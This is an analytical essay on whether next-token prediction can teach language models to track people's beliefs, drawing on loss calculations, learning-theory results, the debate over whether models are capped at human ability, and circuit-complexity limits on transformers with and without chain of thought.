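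The experiment suggests that the story so far helps a language model predict what comes next, and that roughly the same parts are difficult for the model as for a reader. It is unclear whether tracking the characters' minds has anything to do with this. Underwood warns that a model may just predict that whatever is going on will continue. He also notes that three pages may be the wrong scale, because readers who talk about surprise often mean larger questions, such as who the murderer is.

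### The size of the reward

A false-belief story isolates the contribution of mental states better than a murder does. Suppose Maria moves the letter from the drawer to her coat pocket while Tom is out. The story continues "Tom came home and went to get his letter from the", and the next word is "drawer". A model that doesn't keep track of what Tom knows might give "drawer" and "pocket" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that does might give "drawer" 0.95. On this token it saves

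ln(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.64 nats

When the story goes the other way, the more confident model loses 2.30 nats. If "drawer" comes next 95% of the time, the average saving is 0.95 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 2.30, or about 0.49 nats.

Such tokens are rare. If one token in 10,000 depends on tracking a belief like Tom's, reducing the loss on each by 0.64 nats lowers the average loss by about 0.00006 nats per token. The detective's announcement has an even smaller effect. Raising the probability of the culprit's name from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the loss on the name by 2.2 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token when averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens. The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the real frequency may be higher because what characters know also affects what they say, ask, and avoid mentioning.

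A model could still learn from a signal this faint. No developer would notice a change of 0.00006 on a graph of the loss, but the average is small because these tokens are rare, not because each has a weak effect. When a model gives "drawer" too low a probability, training on that token adjusts the parameters just as it would for any other badly predicted token. A trillion tokens of training text would contain 100 million tokens of this kind.

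Sutskever made a similar point about colours in his conversation with Huang. Networks trained only on text had learned that red is more like orange than like blue. His explanation was that information about the visible world gets into text slowly, but there is a great deal of text. He estimated that a person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, and so depends heavily on other sources, whereas a network can learn from trillions. He thought more text could make up for less of other kinds of experience, and doubted that there is a sharp line between what text can and can't teach.

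The quantity of text is only a partial answer. A network of limited size can't learn everything, so a skill that saves 0.00006 nats competes for space with everything that saves more, including a great many facts and habits of phrasing. A small network would probably leave it out, and a larger one would probably have room for it. And if a shortcut already handles most of the 100 million examples, only the rest help the network learn the real skill.

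### From the next token to the next fifty

Another objection is that next-token training produces text that is fluent from sentence to sentence but doesn't hold together. A model might write a page of natural sentences in which Tom knows where the letter is, though he has no way of knowing. Cao and Vempala's theorem is relevant because its proof turns any reliable way of catching such mistakes into a way of lowering the loss.

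The proof begins with a test applied to the next *k* tokens. Suppose *k* is 50 and the test flags passages in which someone acts on information they couldn't have. If it flags 5% of real continuations and 15% of the model's, its advantage *a* is 0.1.

Cao and Vempala use the test to build a better model. They take the probability *q*(*s*) that the model gives to each possible continuation *s*, and reduce it slightly if the test flags *s*:

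q′(s) = q(s) × e^(−a·d(s)) / Z

Here *d*(*s*) is 1 if the test flags the continuation and 0 if it doesn't, and dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. With an advantage of 0.1, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each flagged continuation by about 0.90 before dividing by *Z*. After the division, the flagged share of the model's continuations has fallen from 15% to 13.8%, and every other continuation is about 1.4% more probable.

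Since 95% of real continuations are in the unflagged group, real text becomes more probable on average. In this example, the loss over the 50 tokens falls by 0.0094 nats, or 0.00019 per token. The reduction depends on how often the test flags each kind of text, but it is always at least *a*²/4*k* per token, which is 0.00005 nats here.

The division by *k* arises because overlapping windows can't all be adjusted at once. A window of 50 tokens can start at any position, so Cao and Vempala sort the windows into 50 sets, with the windows in each set lying end to end. They then adjust the set in which the test has the largest advantage, since that advantage must be at least as large as the average. So the model gets one improvement for every 50 tokens.

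Next they show that a recurrent network can make this adjustment. To turn probabilities for whole continuations back into a probability for the next token, the network goes through every possible 50-token continuation and adds up the probabilities of those that fit. It keeps one copy of its working memory from the start of the window and uses a second copy as scratch space. The simplest construction copies the entire network, which roughly doubles its size with every improvement. Copying only the working memory and adding the test increases the size much less at each step.

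Nobody has to write such tests down. If the best network of one size has a loss within *a*²/4*k* of the loss of the best network of the next size up, the smaller network already passes every test of limited size, including the test of which characters know what.

The guarantee doesn't hold at sizes where the next step up still brings a large improvement. There can't be many of these sizes. The loss starts no higher than that of uniform guessing and never goes below zero, so it can fall by *a*²/4*k* only a limited number of times. For the same *a* and *k*, and text made of two symbols, the limit is about 13,900. Cao and Vempala choose their starting size at random from a range with ten times that many sizes, so their first choice works with probability at least 0.9.

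This is a strong reply to the objection about local coherence, at least for ideal training of recurrent networks. The test can use the whole story so far, so it can detect a contradiction between the next 50 tokens and the first chapter. But each comparison starts from a real document, so the guarantee covers how well a model continues that document for *k* tokens and doesn't extend to a whole novel that the model writes on its own.

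### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about recurrent networks trained to the lowest possible loss. Today's large models are transformers, and gradient descent can fail to reach that loss.

The networks in the proof are also far beyond what anyone could run. Their size grows as *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/*a*⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test they have to pass. This growth is polynomial, which complexity theory counts as modest, but in the two-symbol example the smallest network in Cao and Vempala's procedure has more than 160 billion nodes, even for the tiniest test. The bound on the procedure's running time is much worse, because every improvement adds another round of going through all the possible continuations. In the same example, the number of steps the procedure allows has more than 200,000 digits.

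Cao and Vempala think that exponential running time is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as their factoring example. They suggest that faster methods could replace the search through every continuation when the text has a more helpful structure. Stories are probably more like this second kind, at least if the goal is only to match human readers. Readers follow what Tom knows in a few seconds, so if what their brains do is computable, there must be an efficient way to do it.

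Rare skills are a more serious difficulty. A test's advantage is an average over all positions in the text. If one token in 10,000 depends on a character's belief, only 50 of every 10,000 windows contain such a token. A test that detects mistakes only on those tokens can't have an advantage above 0.005, however badly the model does on them. The guaranteed reduction in loss is then about 0.0000001 nats per token. To rule out such a test, the theorem requires a network about 160,000 times as large as it does for a test with an advantage of 0.1.

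Getting Tom's drawer right is worth about 0.00006 nats per token. The theorem's figure is far smaller because it is a minimum that has to hold for any test. The theorem is good evidence against the general claim that predicting one token at a time can't teach anything longer than one token, but it is much too weak to show that a particular model tracks beliefs.

### Whether training finds it

Even if tracking beliefs would lower the loss, gradient descent may not discover how to do it. Cao and Vempala mention a simple puzzle on which next-token training fails. Several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given target. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to look ahead to find the right path.

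During training, however, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get every later step right by continuing along the path it is on. Once it learns this trick, little in its training teaches it to look ahead, and it chooses the first step no better than chance. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, or setting up the puzzle differently, can solve the problem.

A detective novel has a structure similar to the puzzle's. A model needs to solve the crime only to predict the first time the culprit is named. After that, it can copy the name, and the detective's explanation makes the rest of the chapter easier to predict. But the puzzle is hard to learn partly because it can't be broken into smaller parts, whereas a novel offers many easier inferences along the way, such as who is frightened and who is lying. A model that has learned to make those is closer to learning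 to identify the culprit.

Models have sometimes learned something from next-token training that nobody set out to teach them. Sutskever told Huang about a small recurrent network that OpenAI trained, before GPT-1, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons came to represent whether the review was positive or negative. The reviewer's attitude is a simple mental state, but it affects many of the words in a review, so tracking it improves prediction much more than tracking an occasional false belief does.

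Astral Codex Ten describes a more intricate example from Anthropic, whose researchers studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The text doesn't state these quantities, so the model had to learn to compute them because they help to predict the next token. However, every document with fixed line lengths contains many line breaks, and they follow an exact rule, so experiments on the insides of models are still needed to show whether training has also found a way to track beliefs.

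A mechanism could also work on familiar stories and fail elsewhere. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, a low loss on ordinary text would poorly predict how well a model handles a social situation that few people have written about.

### Prediction without understanding

Some sceptics would accept that a model can predict what characters do but deny that it understands them. One such objection is that the model only produces tokens. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to thinking that a picture can't show a red flower because a computer stores it as ones and zeros. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that tokens can't carry an understanding of people, but it doesn't show that a particular model has that understanding.

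In his version of the argument, Sutskever moves from better prediction to "real understanding" without defining understanding independently of prediction, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claim. A model can also lower its loss by learning spelling, dates or the layout of web pages, which have little to do with a story's characters.

A more useful standard is what the model keeps track of and how widely it uses that information. A system has a better claim to having a model of people if it represents where Tom thinks the letter is separately from where the letter is, and updates each when the story warrants it. It should also use the same information to predict what Tom will say to Maria and how he will feel when he opens the drawer. A stored list of plots is not a model of people, even if it often gives the right next word.

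Even if a model predicts the next word as accurately as a person, no one has to call this understanding. Small changes to a story are a good way to test how widely a model can apply what it has learned. If Maria phones Tom to say she has moved the letter to her coat, the word after "went to get his letter from the" should probably be "pocket". A model that has only learned that people in such stories look in the old place will still predict "drawer".

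## Whether the people who wrote the text set a ceiling

Even when a model tracks where Tom thinks the letter is, it learned to do so from text that people wrote. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects the view that such a model can at best match those people, but explains the argument for it. According to that argument, one way to predict human writing perfectly is to model the humans who write it, so a model doesn't need to learn anything that they don't know or can't do.

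If the people who wrote the text set a ceiling on what a model can learn about people, that ceiling would be at the human level, so it would not rule out human-level understanding. Only a stronger claim, that text holds less than its writers understood, would rule that out. But even the weaker claim is wrong, for reasons that affect what a model could learn about people from their writing.

### Writing a text and predicting it

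In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replies that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Writing the list takes only multiplication, but predicting it takes factoring. Another page might list hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A few lines of code can produce the list, but predicting the original text would require reversing the function.

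In other cases, people write down outcomes they didn't have to predict. Scientists, for example, report the results of experiments that they might not have needed to run if they could have predicted the results. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. People may have posted the games online, but a model would have to play like Stockfish to predict the moves well. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors write case notes on a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

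Much writing about people is like the doctors' notes. A woman can write in her diary that her brother left the table when their father mentioned money, without knowing why he left. People also write about themselves. In Ickes's experiments, strangers earned only about 20% of the points for guessing each other's thoughts, but the people who had the thoughts supplied the answer key. A model trained on transcripts with the key attached would learn from the key, not the guesses. Letters, memoirs and online confessions resemble the key, though their writers may be mistaken or dishonest. Fiction is different because its characters have only the thoughts that an author gave them, so the author's understanding of people limits what a novel can teach.

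Yudkowsky also gives the example of an actress who knows someone well. She might play that person on stage and correctly guess which mistakes they would make, without being equally error-prone herself. Similarly, to predict that Tom will look in the drawer in the false-belief story, a model has to account for Tom's mistake while keeping track of the letter's real location in Maria's pocket.

His most extreme example is someone who makes up a series of nonsense words ending with "mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but a mind that could give that word a probability of 20% after reading the speaker's entire social media history would be far beyond any human. Next-token training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction until the model reaches the entropy floor, and there is no reason for that floor to match human skill.

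### What training rewards and what a network learns

The most disputed claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human, which the essay calls "naked mathematical truth". In a reply, one critic agreed that human intelligence doesn't cap the task but objected that the claim compares a task with an ability. How hard a task is depends on how well someone has to do it. The human brain also predicts its sensory input, and predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as open-ended as predicting the internet perfectly, but people do it only well enough to get by. GPT-4 would fail at what humans do, and humans would fail at predicting web pages as well as GPT-4 does, so the comparison doesn't rank one above the other.

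The critic's other objection, which matters more for social modelling, is that rewarding an ability in training tells us little about whether the learner will acquire it. People have a strong incentive to predict winning lottery numbers but still can't, and offering someone a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP in five minutes doesn't make them more able to do it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games may have learned only to choose at random.

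A network also has limited capacity, and the critic expects it to use that capacity where it improves prediction most. Predicting someone's random slips would take far too much capacity. For systematic mistakes, the method that needs the least may be to reproduce the process that leads to them. A model might then predict Tom's errors by reasoning as Tom does, which is closer to imitation than the example of the actress suggests.

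Yudkowsky answered that his claim was only about what the training rewards. He meant that being human isn't enough to solve the task, in reply to people who thought that imitating human text could never produce more than human ability. He agreed that the broader comparison his critic had attacked was false. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the argument irrelevant unless someone shows that networks of a realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, can get that good at prediction. It's fair to ask for that evidence from someone making a forecast, but refuting the ceiling claim doesn't require it, because that claim was that human authorship alone makes greater ability impossible.

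Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would say, or by predicting what people would say. One could test this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, and the weaknesses of the people who wrote its training text would matter more. For example, a model that reasons about a suspected lie the way people usually write about one might share their tendency to believe what they hear.

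### A limit that people share

Yudkowsky took it for granted that GPT would never succeed with large primes. Cao and Vempala prove this in an appendix, on the assumption that factoring is hard. They consider documents of length *n* of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", padded with spaces, where p₁ and p₂ are random primes with *n*/4 digits each and every digit is one token. They assume that for any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, there is a size beyond which it factors such products at most 1% of the time.

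To prove this, suppose an efficient next-token model could complete these documents correctly more often than that, however long the numbers were. Anyone could then factor a number by putting it into the sentence and letting the model finish. That would be an efficient factoring algorithm, which the assumption rules out. So every efficient model fails almost completely on numbers beyond some size, though the proof doesn't give that size.

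Chain of thought and further training don't remove this limit, as long as the whole process remains efficient, because the assumption covers every efficient algorithm. The result therefore applies to the systems people use, unlike many theoretical limits. But it doesn't rule out human-level social modelling, because people understand each other without being able to factor such numbers.

Some thoughts may similarly be as hard to recover from what a person says as two primes are from their product. But then the person's friends couldn't recover them either, unless they had information that the model lacked. Such a hardness result could show that people will always be partly opaque, but it would put the limit below human performance only if human brains could do something that no efficient algorithm can.

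### Models that play better than their teachers

Chess offers a direct test of whether a predictor can surpass its sources, because players have ratings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on records of human games from the website Lichess. They gave the models only the text of the games, with no board, rules or ratings, and left out players above a chosen rating. One model trained only on players rated up to 1000, and another only on players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of around 1500.

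This is surprising because a model that predicted perfectly and drew its moves from its own predictions would not have done it. Suppose *k* players contribute equally to the training data in every position, and write R(f) for the average quality of a player's moves. A perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its quality is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

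An average can't exceed the highest value in it. The models surpassed their teachers only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves with exactly the probabilities the model gives them. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. If weak players make different blunders, each blunder gets few votes, so the program rarely plays it.

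For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but in a few positions it rose by more than 5. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its training games were less varied, and they found that players in those games chose more similar moves in common positions.

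The same reasoning applies to judgments about people. Suppose 100 people write down why Tom is angry. Sixty are right, and the other 40 give many different wrong reasons. A model that reproduces these frequencies is right 60% of the time, but one that gives the most common answer is right every time. If 60 people share the same misconception, though, the most common answer is wrong. Shared misconceptions are a real problem in social judgment. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review recognised only 47% of lies, so if a lie deceives people at the average rate, the majority will believe it.

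A model can also surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that with two writers, *a* and *b*, a model that matches their combined output can outperform both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well each writer does on a question, *g* is the probability that a text on that question comes from that writer, and E is the average over questions. In other words, each writer must tend to write more about the questions on which they do better. Suppose a nurse is right about patients 90% of the time and about schoolchildren 50% of the time, the reverse is true of a teacher, and each writes 80% of the texts on their own subject. Without taking a majority vote, the model is then right 82% of the time on both subjects, while each writer averages 70% across the two.

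Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on invented facts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have known them already. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When the experts wrote mainly about their own specialities, a model trained on text from enough of them got nearly everything right, even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

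Combining knowledge was much harder. For example, one expert might know who Maria's employer is and another might know which city that employer is in, but nobody knows both. A model had learned nearly all the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that individual experts did know. It answered 34% of new questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. This rose to 37% when the wording of the training paragraphs was varied, and to more than 60% when the model could write out the intermediate step. Knowledge of people often comes in such pieces, so a base model may contain everything it needs for a good inference about someone and still fail to make it in one pass.

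None of these experiments shows a model discovering something entirely new. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, and Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their framework.

Mathematics now provides such evidence for AI systems in general. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors* mentions the unit distance problem, on which an AI made progress by applying an idea from another subfield. But the systems behind such results have had training beyond next-token prediction, so their success is weak evidence of what a base model can do. Their success also may not carry over to social modelling, because a computer can check a proof, but often nobody can check a guess about why Tom was angry.

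### Guessing the next word

Base models already surpass people at the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

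Part of the gap may arise because people aren't used to the way models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. A single guess doesn't measure a probability distribution, so in a second experiment they asked people how likely one token was compared with another and estimated human perplexity from the answers. People again did worse than fairly small models, though the estimate assumed that all participants had the same probabilities in mind.

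*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' lead may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that they could still be poor at planning. Research on reading supports the first point. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, by Oh and Linzen, draws on how long people spend on each word, since readers usually take longer over words they didn't expect. Up to about 2022, language models that predicted text better also produced probabilities that matched reading times better. With larger models and more training data, the relationship reversed, because the models assigned high probabilities to words that surprised human readers.

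Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between language models' predictions and people's reading times to memory. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to expect "Tupelo", which many readers have never learned or have forgotten. The mismatch is especially large for proper names, and larger for more powerful models. Transformers can also look back at any earlier word in the context window, so they give the words in a repeated passage probabilities near 1, whereas people who have read the passage before predict it less accurately. Oh and Linzen describe their evidence as preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary reading, not from experiments that vary what readers know or remember.

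Knowing facts such as Elvis's birthplace doesn't help anyone work out what a character believes. Few tokens depend on a character's beliefs, so a model could predict text much better than people overall and still do worse than them on those tokens. As a model gets better at predicting text, its probabilities can also become a worse guide to how people read. Readers often stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty. A model might still answer correctly if asked whether the sentence confuses people. But its probability for the next word estimates how the text will continue, while a reader's surprise depends on what that reader knows, remembers and has misunderstood.

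## Limits on what a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each new token, however much it has learned from text. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer. If so, a long enough problem will need more steps than the layers can perform. Computer scientists have proved theorems based on this idea, and some of them are relevant to stories about people.

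### Circuits of fixed depth

The theorems compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each read some bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

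Each circuit reads inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length *n*. The class TC0 contains every yes-or-no problem that such a family can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³, and the depth stays fixed. Each gate can read any number of inputs. These circuits can do many operations at once but only a fixed number in a row, which is enough to count, sort a list or multiply two long numbers.

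*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a transformer that answers at once falls inside TC0. Researchers usually assume that its numbers have about log *n* bits of precision for a text of *n* tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision didn't grow with *n*, a transformer couldn't spread its attention evenly over a long text, because each token's weight of 1/*n* would round to zero. Unlimited precision is unrealistic because a single number could then hold an entire book.

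The proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The hardest operation is averaging *n* numbers in the attention step, which majority gates can do. Joining these circuits gives a circuit for the layer, and stacking the layers gives one for the whole transformer. If each layer needs 20 levels of gates, a model with 80 layers needs 1,600, however long the text is. The converse nearly holds, in that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the lists of numbers that represent the tokens may grow polynomially with the length of the text.

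None of this depends on an unproved assumption. But nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Theorists believe many do, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026.

### Five envelopes

Suppose Maria puts Tom's letter in the first of five identical envelopes in a row. While Tom watches, she swaps the first envelope with the third, and then the third with the fourth. Tom leaves the room. Maria then swaps the second with the fourth, the first with the fifth, and the second with the fifth. Tom last saw the letter move to the fourth position, so he will look there. It has since moved to the second position and then to the fifth.

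This is a false-belief story with more changes to track. Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the five envelopes, and answering the question means composing several permutations, or finding the single rearrangement that results from doing them in order. Maria's first two swaps take the letter to fourth place, but in the opposite order they would leave it in third, so counting how often she made each kind of swap is not enough.

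In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. The circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow as log *n*. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. If NC1 also contains problems that TC0 does not, then tracking the five envelopes is outside TC0, and every transformer that answers immediately must fail on some sufficiently long series of swaps. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this argument works.

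Whether NC1 is larger than TC0 still seems to be unknown. A proof that it is would have answered the question Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open. AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in the following months, but the best-known results concerned other questions. *Open No More* (2026), on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, mentions a proof that programs with very little memory gain nothing from random choices. The same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a separation between two classes of circuits that add and multiply, rather than circuits of logic gates. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

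However, expert belief is now slightly weaker evidence than it was. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes how an AI-assisted paper in October refuted two 50-year-old conjectures about how fast certain problems can be solved. Experts had believed in both cases that no faster method existed.

Even if NC1 is larger, the envelope problem doesn't set a limit below human performance. The result covers only models that answer at once, and long series of swaps are rare in ordinary life. In principle, a person could follow a story of any length by remembering the current arrangement and updating it at each swap, since there are only 120 possible arrangements. But most people without notes would probably lose track within a few dozen swaps.

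The theorem also doesn't specify the length at which a particular model must fail, and that length could be very large. A model can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. If a round takes two layers, a model with 28 layers can do 14 rounds, enough to combine 16,384 swaps. Whether training finds such a method is a separate question.

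### What writing out the steps changes

With chain of thought, a model can write "the letter is now in third place" after the first swap and "now in fourth place" after the second. Each step depends only on the last line it wrote and the next swap, which a few layers can handle, and the number of steps can grow with the story. How much this helps depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write, as the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect show:

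| Intermediate tokens for a text of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, following a fixed list of rules. A transformer can't store the tape, so in the proofs it writes a log of what the machine does at each step. To take the next step, it adds up all the past moves to find the machine's position, looks back in the log for the machine's last visit there, and reads what the machine wrote.

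These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them. They also allow numerical precision to grow with the length of the text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with chain of thought. The signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero.

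Qiao and colleagues find a related problem even with unlimited precision. In a text of *n* tokens, changing one token other than the last can change the output of a transformer with *L* layers by at most

C × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n

where C is a constant for that transformer. This goes to zero as the text gets longer, so in a long enough story, a single "not" would leave almost no trace in the next token's probabilities. But long enough is extremely long here. With 28 layers, and leaving C aside, the expression doesn't fall below 1 until the text has about 10^57 tokens.

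An agent with an external memory doesn't have this limit. It can read a little at a time, write down what it needs and come back to it later, as a person does with a notebook. Qiao and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that gives the same answers. People have finite brains too and lose track of long calculations, so a limit that appears only at unbounded lengths doesn't distinguish them from transformers.

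A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length cannot solve problems that need more than polynomial time. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method works in general. A person couldn't find such a group through social skill either.

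### A limit that needs no assumption

In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on single-pass transformers that holds whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ. It concerns function composition, a chain of look-ups in which each answer determines where to look next. For example, to find out who started a rumour, one looks up who told Tom, then who told that person, and so on.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, works out what the theorem implies for real models. A transformer with *L* layers can't complete a chain of *L* look-ups in one pass if

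H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here *n* is the length of the text and *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are units that gather information from the text, and each one handles lists of *d* numbers with *p* bits of precision. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, has 28 heads per layer, lists of 128 numbers and 16 bits of precision, so the left side of the formula is 57,344. The theorem applies to this model only if the text has at least about 10^(10^34) tokens. Even for a single layer with the same heads, the text would need about 10^76 tokens.

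So the theorem is unconditional but doesn't cover any text that anyone will ever read. It also stops applying once a model writes out the chain. Chen, Peng and Wu showed that this makes the problem exponentially easier.

Kurtulush tested whether writing out steps matters at ordinary lengths. Three open-weight models answered up to 800 questions from each of five standard tests, once directly and once with chain of thought. On two sets of mathematics problems, chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy on school word problems, for example, rose from 40% to 94%. On two tests of mostly factual knowledge, the gain was at most 4.6 points.

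This pattern fits the idea that a single pass runs out of sequential steps, though the models may have seen some of the factual questions in training. Writing more doesn't always help, since the smallest model scored 29 points lower on a programming test with chain of thought. None of the tests was about understanding people. Working out why Tom is angry might be like a word problem, where each conclusion depends on the one before, or more like recognising a familiar situation.

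### How many hidden steps trained models manage

A puzzle that Cao and Vempala mention offers a more direct way to count hidden steps. The task is to find which of several paths from one starting point leads to a target. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models only for the first step on the right path. All the paths had the same length, so nothing near the start revealed the answer, and a model had to work out in one pass which path led to the target. Each model trained on a single path length and got credit only for the final answer.

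A small transformer with eight layers learned to handle three hidden steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five after extra training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that outsiders can't train, handled seven after seeing a few examples. Xu and colleagues counted a model as successful at a given number of steps if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin, so a successful model was not necessarily right most of the time.

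Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that had learned from five-step paths could solve some paths of up to eight steps. When models wrote out their search, they solved paths of 20 steps, the longest Xu and colleagues tried, after only 20 rounds of adjustment to their parameters.

The models stopped at three or five steps because of what they learned in training, not because their number of layers was fixed. Adding layers or heads to the small transformer didn't help, and in earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on short and long paths together handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

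These figures are hard to translate into social terms because a step along a path isn't a level of nested belief. Seven hidden steps therefore can't be compared with the two levels that adults handle comfortably. If most everyday judgments about people need only a few inferences in a row, one pass through the model may be enough. A long story in which each character misreads the last one's mistake would more likely require the model to write out its steps, and people tend to work through such stories slowly too.

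### Whether errors pile up

If models depend on long chains of thought, the length of the chain could itself be a problem. Yann LeCun has argued that any system that produces text token by token is bound to go astray. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and there is no way back. The probability that a text of *n* tokens is still acceptable is then

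P = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token text has only a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. LeCun concluded that more training can't fix this and that the model's design has to change.

The formula follows from its assumptions, but they describe language models poorly. It treats errors as independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to repair. A model that writes "the letter is in second place" can notice two lines later that this contradicts an earlier line. If a text that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r* at each token, the share of the time it spends on track settles at

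r / (r + e)

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91% for text of any length. People also speak one word at a time and sometimes say the wrong thing, but they still finish conversations.

Recent AI results in mathematics are a hard test of LeCun's formula, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Aaronson reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about 10% of roughly 4,000 open problems, with around three hours of heavy computing on each. Suppose a typical attempt took 100,000 tokens. If just one token in a thousand contained a fatal error, the chance of success under the formula would be below 10^−43. To succeed 10% of the time, the model would have to make fewer than three fatal errors per 100,000 tokens, or be able to recover from its mistakes.

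This refutes the claim that errors must grow out of control in every long text. It is weaker evidence about social reasoning, because mathematics offers unusually good ways to check one's work. If a model misreads Tom's worry as jealousy early on, it may interpret everything afterwards as further evidence of jealousy. People make this kind of mistake too, so what matters is whether models make it more often, and the formula has no bearing on that.

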